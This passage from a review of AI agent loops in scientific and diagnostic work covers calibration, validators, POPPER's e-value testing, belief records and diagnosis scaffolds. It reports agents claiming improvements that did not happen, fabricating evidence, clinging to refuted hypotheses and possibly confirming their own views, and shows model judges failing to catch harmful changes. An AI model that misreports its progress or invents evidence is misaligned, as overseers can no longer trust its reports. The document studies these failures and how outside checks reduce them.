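Records of past successes and failures can repair calibration. When Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, fitted to known outcomes, to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so it does not make the model better at telling good patches from bad ones. Because GPT-5.2-Codex distinguishes them so weakly, most corrected estimates would lie near the overall success rate of 35 per cent, and few patches would pass a threshold of 0.8. A loop investigating a new scientific question may also lack a comparable record for calculating the correction.

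Asking the reviewer to find faults helped some models. In one case, a one-line fix failed, though an ordinary review had given it an 85 per cent chance of working. A reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would discard the new information, and gave the fix a 25 per cent chance. Across the tasks, this instruction reduced Gemini's and Claude's confidence more for patches that failed than for those that worked, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.2-Codex became equally doubtful about both, so its estimates were closer to the truth on average but no better at identifying failures.

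Doubt in the middle of a task did not reliably predict failure either. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58 to 17 per cent, and it fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. An agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would have abandoned many successful runs.

The way a model's answer settles during reasoning can be useful in training. Gai and colleagues penalised a small model for reaching the correct answer too early and rewarded it for approaching the answer gradually. Its accuracy on a hard arithmetic puzzle was 61.1 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent under ordinary reinforcement learning. The training compared the model's intermediate answers with the correct ones, so the improvement depended on an outside check, although the paper's abstract says the method needs no external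 labels.

Real results also helped the judges in *Rehearse*. When they saw a few similar earlier changes and whether each had worked, their accuracy late in a run rose from 56.9 to 83.5 per cent, though they gave verdicts on 77 per cent of pairs, down from 85. Showing them the whole history raised accuracy only to 70.8 per cent. Adding recorded reasons for past failures to the few similar changes lowered accuracy from 83.5 to 80.6 per cent.

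## What outside checks repair

A model may misjudge its own hypotheses because it is a poor judge or because it lacks the information it needs. A stronger model might judge better, but only an outside check can supply the missing information.

### One agent, three validators

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) separated these causes by changing only the validator. The agent edited a website to persuade more visitors to sign up. In each cycle, it made a change and explained why the change would help, and the validator accepted the change or restored the previous version.

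A program simulated the visitors and calculated the number of signups from four properties of the site: whether the page had a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps it took to sign up, and how long the text was. Within a run, the same site always produced the same number, so a rise or fall could not be due to chance. The program ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach.

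One validator accepted every change the agent reported as an improvement. The second was a stronger model that read the site's files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts, but did not see the signups. Its prompt included instructions to demand evidence and reject by default, and a warning that decorative additions could drive visitors away. The third accepted a change only if the measured signups rose. Each validator was used for three six-cycle runs. The table converts Park and Choi's rates into counts.

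| Validator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that lowered signups | Real improvements rejected | Average final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 18 | 10 | 0 of 8 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the text | 9 | 4 | 3 of 8 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 |

The site started with 33.3 signups on average. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56 per cent of those cycles brought none. The stronger model was more selective, yet 44 per cent of the changes it accepted made the site worse. It was only about 1.6 times as likely to accept an improvement as a harmful change, so its approval was weak evidence that a change had helped. The zeros in the last row follow from the rule for accepting changes and are not a finding.

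In one cycle, the stronger model accepted a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean improvement. Signups fell by 23 because the page had become too large. The model could have worked out the page's size from the files, but they didn't show how strongly size affected these visitors.

On a second task, the site had to meet five stated requirements, such as having exactly three signup steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The files contained everything the same judge needed, and it accepted no unproductive changes, so it could judge well when it had the evidence. The validator that relied on the agent's own report did not check that report against the requirements, so half of the changes it accepted were still unproductive.

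The outside check helped mainly by blocking bad changes. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether each change had passed, the final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 it reached when it also saw the signup figures. Without an outside check, early gains could be lost. In one run governed by the agent's own report, signups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles, then fell to 91 as the agent added a testimonial and other standard marketing features.

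This was a small pilot with one agent model and simulated visitors. Park and Choi also wrote the rules for how visitors responded, so the size of the gap depends partly on their choices. Their original plan counted an accepted change as false progress only if signups stayed exactly the same, and by that definition all three validators would have scored zero on the first task. They disclosed that they had revised the definition, and the revision seems reasonable because accepting a harmful change is worse than accepting a useless one.

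One of the judge's supposed mistakes shows a limit of the outside check. The agent removed the step where visitors confirm their email address, and signups rose by 7. The judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. A website's owner might well agree with the judge, but the simulator counted only signups.

### Repeated tests and e-values

Real experiments also involve luck, so an agent can mistake a chance result for a real effect. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. An agent that accepts its idea whenever p is 0.1 or less will wrongly accept it in 10 per cent of tests where no effect exists. If it runs up to five independent tests of this kind and stops at the first success, its chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. *Sound Agentic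 Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* warns that agents make this problem worse because they can quickly produce plausible analyses and revise them endlessly.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that controls this error. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute hypotheses. Given a hypothesis such as "this gene regulates that protein", POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis that the gene does not regulate the protein. One agent designs a test, and another analyses the data and reports a p-value. The scaffold converts each p-value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together.

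An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from data, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a £1 bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. A large payout is evidence against the null hypothesis because bets at fair odds rarely pay that much.

Multiplying e-values is like staking the whole payout on the next test. The total after i tests is

Eᵢ = e₁ × e₂ × … × eᵢ.

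An agent can check this total after every test and stop whenever it likes, for the following reasons.

1. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the total so far is Eᵢ₋₁. The next e-value averages at most 1, whatever the earlier results were, so the next total averages at most Eᵢ₋₁.
2. The total therefore never grows on average. Choosing when to stop cannot change this, just as a gambler cannot beat a fair game by choosing when to leave. Since the total starts at 1, its average when the agent stops is at most 1.
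3. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 10 at most 10 per cent of the time. If it reached 10 more often, those cases alone would push the average above 1.

Rejecting the null hypothesis only when the total reaches 1/α keeps the probability of a false rejection to at most α. For a 10 per cent error rate, the threshold is 10.

POPPER converts p-values into e-values with the formula e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, this becomes e = 0.5/√p. When the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average e-value is exactly 1.

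Suppose the first test gives a p-value of 0.04. The e-value is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, which is below 10, so the agent runs another test. The second test gives a p-value of 0.01 and an e-value of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Multiplying the two e-values gives 12.5, which is above 10, so the agent can reject the null hypothesis and stop.

Being able to stop at any time makes the threshold harder to reach. A single test can reach it only with a p-value of 0.0025 or less, and a completely unsuccessful test, with a p-value of 1, halves the total.

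In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein immune cells use as a signal. A test of physical interactions between proteins gave a p-value of 1, so the total fell to 0.5. A test of whether the activity of ZAP70 rises and falls with that of related genes gave 0.0088, raising the total to 2.67. A third test produced no result. A fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave 0.00047, and the published total is 30.78. The three p-values alone would give about 61.5, so the program seems to have counted the missing result as a p-value of 1. Both totals pass the threshold.

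### What POPPER achieved and what it assumes

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on hypotheses from published research in six fields and on two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate immune proteins. To measure how often it accepted false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data so that no real relation remained. The table gives the percentage of false hypotheses, then of true ones, that POPPER accepted when using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a target error rate of 10 per cent.

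| Method | Published findings | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 / 63.8 | 8.2 / 58.0 | 8.5 / 59.1 |
| POPPER with Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31.1 / 74.1 | 26.4 / 80.0 | 17.3 / 65.0 |
| POPPER without its relevance check | 13.4 / 61.0 | 34.0 / 89.7 | 30.0 / 71.7 |

POPPER met the target within the margin of error. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, did not, because it assumes independent tests and does not allow for stopping early. Nine computational biologists who attempted some of the interleukin-2 problems had error and success rates similar to POPPER's, but POPPER was 9.7 times as fast. That comparison covered only 18 problems, so it could easily have missed a real difference in those rates.

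The guarantee depends on three assumptions.

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test must be true as well.
- Each p-value must be valid given everything the agent has already seen. POPPER's design agent therefore sees only the names and descriptions of the data tables, not their contents, when it chooses a test. The model's training must also be independent of the data, which is hard to guarantee for public datasets.
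- The decision to stop must depend only on results already obtained.

A weak model can violate these assumptions. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78 per cent of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses, even though it used the same formula to combine the evidence.

The assumption about individual tests is the hardest to satisfy, and the ZAP70 example shows why. ZAP70 is active mainly in T cells, a type of immune cell that also produces interleukin-2. Tissues with more T cells could therefore show more activity in both ZAP70 and the related genes, even if ZAP70 had no effect on interleukin-2. A small p-value would correctly show that the activities are related, but it would not refute the null hypothesis that ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2.

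POPPER uses a language model to screen out such tests. Without the screening, error rates in the second and third columns of results rose to 30 per cent or more. But the screening depends on the model's judgement. In a sample of 90 proposed tests, the model rated 85 per cent as strongly relevant, while the researchers passed 77 per cent. Shuffling the data removes misleading relations like the one created by T cells, so the measured error rates do not show how often such relations would lead POPPER to a wrong conclusion.

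Even with a 10 per cent error rate, POPPER can accept more false hypotheses than true ones. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. If POPPER accepts 60 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones, it accepts 30 true hypotheses and 95 false ones, so 76 per cent of its acceptances are wrong. This problem matters for language models because they can generate hypotheses so easily. Huang and colleagues acknowledge it and point to an existing procedure that uses e-values to limit the share of false discoveries.

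### Keeping a record of beliefs

POPPER uses a formula to turn results into evidence. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol leaves that step to the model but keeps every earlier probability, so a reader can see which result changed the model's estimate and by how much.

Takahara and Mizoguchi also ran a planning agent with the same model and tools but without the protocol. It spent 83 per cent of its classified steps on tests and never updated a stated belief. The comparison does not show which agent reached better conclusions.

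The record also showed that, over three research tasks, every hypothesis that started with confidence above 0.7 ended as "supported", while evidence moved others across 0.5 in both directions. This pattern would have been hard to notice without the record.

Takahara and Mizoguchi offer two readings. The agent may have given high starting probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may have confirmed its own opinion by not testing those hypotheses severely enough.

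How the agent formed its hypotheses gives some support to the first reading. New hypotheses started with an average probability of 0.35, refinements of earlier ones with 0.70, and hypotheses that merged several earlier ones with 0.81. Many of the high probabilities therefore belonged to ideas whose components the agent had already tested. However, the same model proposed the hypotheses, chose the tests, certified the results and set the final probabilities, so any bias towards particular hypotheses could have kept them from being rejected.

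It is also slightly suspicious that all of the agent's hypotheses survived. If ten unrelated hypotheses each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, all ten would be true only about 11 per cent of the time. The agent's hypotheses were few and related, so this is only weak evidence. A better test would have someone else choose the experiments for the hypotheses the agent rates most highly, or plant false hypotheses with high starting probabilities to see whether the agent rejects them.

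Providing a record also does not ensure that a weak model will use it properly. GPT-5.4-mini left 36 per cent of its hypotheses unresolved on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran simulations, but attached none of the results as evidence.

### Four failures in diagnosis

A scaffold can also use its record to control what the agent does next. In *Graph of States*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed such a scaffold to prevent four failures they had seen in agents that diagnose problems.

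- Evidence fabrication: the agent reports evidence that does not exist, such as an error message in a log that is actually normal.
- Context drift: the agent loses track of what it has learned and repeats a check that already ruled out the database.
- Failed backtracking: the agent protects a refuted hypothesis with an unlikely excuse. When an X-ray shows no ankle fracture, it proposes a fracture too small for an X-ray to detect.
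- Early stopping: the agent settles for "memory fault" without finding the leak that used up the memory.

The scaffold stores symptoms, evidence and hypotheses in a graph, with arrows showing which evidence supports or refutes which hypothesis. Only the results of real tool calls can enter the graph as evidence. The hypotheses are arranged in levels from general to specific, and the agent investigates the one it rates most probable at the current level.

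The agent can move to a more specific level only when its leading hypothesis is ahead of the next by a set margin and has a minimum number of supporting results. If new evidence puts a rival ahead of a general hypothesis, the scaffold deletes everything more specific that the agent built on that hypothesis and sends the agent back to the general level.

Luo and colleagues tested the scaffold with GPT-5.1 on 138 medical cases and 150 faults in Lenovo's computer systems. The agent started with the symptoms or an alert and had to request any further evidence. A clinical researcher judged 39.9 per cent of its diagnoses to be exact matches, compared with 26.1 per cent for the best of eight other methods. On the computer faults, the corresponding scores from a model judge were 70.7 and 34.0 per cent. These gains are much larger than the average effect of scaffolds in the study by Ríos-García and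 colleagues. That study compared only two simple scaffolds.

They then looked for each failure in the cases the agents had not solved exactly. The table gives the percentage of these cases that contained each failure.

| Failure | Other methods | Graph of States |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence fabrication | 22.2 | 0 |
| Context drift | 41.3 | 9.7 |
| Failed backtracking | 52.8 | 30.9 |
| Early stopping | 63.9 | 18.8 |
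| Choosing an irrelevant test | 47.2 | 55.9 |

Graph of States also had fewer unsolved cases, so the first four failures fell even further as a share of all cases. However, the researchers classified the failures themselves and knew what their scaffold was meant to prevent.

The remaining failures mostly came from gaps in medical knowledge. In one case, an MRI showed no sign of a suspected spinal infection. An ordinary agent invented a swelling in the bone marrow and kept its diagnosis. With Graph of States, the agent dropped that diagnosis and turned to autoimmune disease, but then chose unhelpful tests until its budget ran out and could name only a broad category of illness. In other cases, the agent obtained the decisive evidence but did not recognise that it contradicted the current hypothesis, so the scaffold did not send the agent back.

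### Training confidence on outcomes

Developers can also use outside results to improve the model's confidence itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to predict at every step whether its current attempt at a task would succeed. Once the attempt ended, each prediction earned a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is 1 minus the Brier score of a single forecast, so the model earns the most on average by stating the true probability.

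In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the average gap between the agent's confidence and its success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version. The agent succeeded about as often as before. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that failure was common, since its average stated confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

The agent also became somewhat better at telling success from failure. On the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of these steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate rose from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent.

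Hathidara then separated two abilities that this overall score combines. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. But when it attempted the same task several times, its confidence was no better than before at predicting which attempts would succeed. In TextWorld, another text game, this second ability did improve during the first few steps.

If the result also holds for hypothesis loops, such training could help an agent decide which problems to hand to a person, but it would be less useful for deciding which of two hypotheses about the same problem is true. This is speculative because the study used small models and games with a clear definition of success.

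Predictions can also look better than they are. In recorded games, training raised the AUROC of confidence predictions from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 across three environments. In two of them, however, a simple formula using only step number and output length outperformed the trained confidence, because long attempts were more likely to fail.

### Problems that outside checks leave unsolved

None of these methods ensures that the true hypothesis is in the candidate set. HypoAgents, the system described in *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (Duan, Tian et al., 2025), shows how a loop can hide this problem. It proposes hypotheses, retrieves passages from research papers, and has a model estimate how probable each passage would be if the hypothesis were true. It then updates the probabilities of the hypotheses and rewrites the most uncertain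 ones.

HypoAgents scales the probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses so that they add up to 1. Over 12 rounds their entropy fell by 0.92, which Duan and colleagues interpret as greater confidence in the hypotheses. But the probabilities would add up to 1 even if every hypothesis were false, so the fall shows only that the system came to favour some hypotheses over others. That comparison is also doubtful, because Bayes' rule compares how well different hypotheses predict the same evidence, whereas HypoAgents retrieves separate passages for each hypothesis.

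An experiment can show that a list of candidates is incomplete if the result contradicts all of them, as the ammonia test does when the list contains only silver and lead. But the agent still has to think of mercury(I) on its own.

An outside check does not ensure that the agent chooses a useful test, either. An instrument can return an accurate reading that is irrelevant to the hypothesis, as some medical tests did in Graph of States. In POPPER's failed runs, 28 per cent of the errors involved tests too weak to settle the question, and another 17 per cent tests that did not follow from the hypothesis.

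Some fields have no quick test. Park and Choi's simulator responded immediately and without random variation, while on a real website it might take weeks of data to distinguish a small improvement from chance. Hathidara's training in ALFWorld used 120 rounds of four tasks with six attempts each, or 2,880 attempts with known outcomes. A field where each experiment takes a year could not provide anything similar. POPPER can avoid the wait by analysing existing data, but only if someone has collected the relevant observations. Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and the sea-floor surveys that persuaded most geologists came about half a century later.
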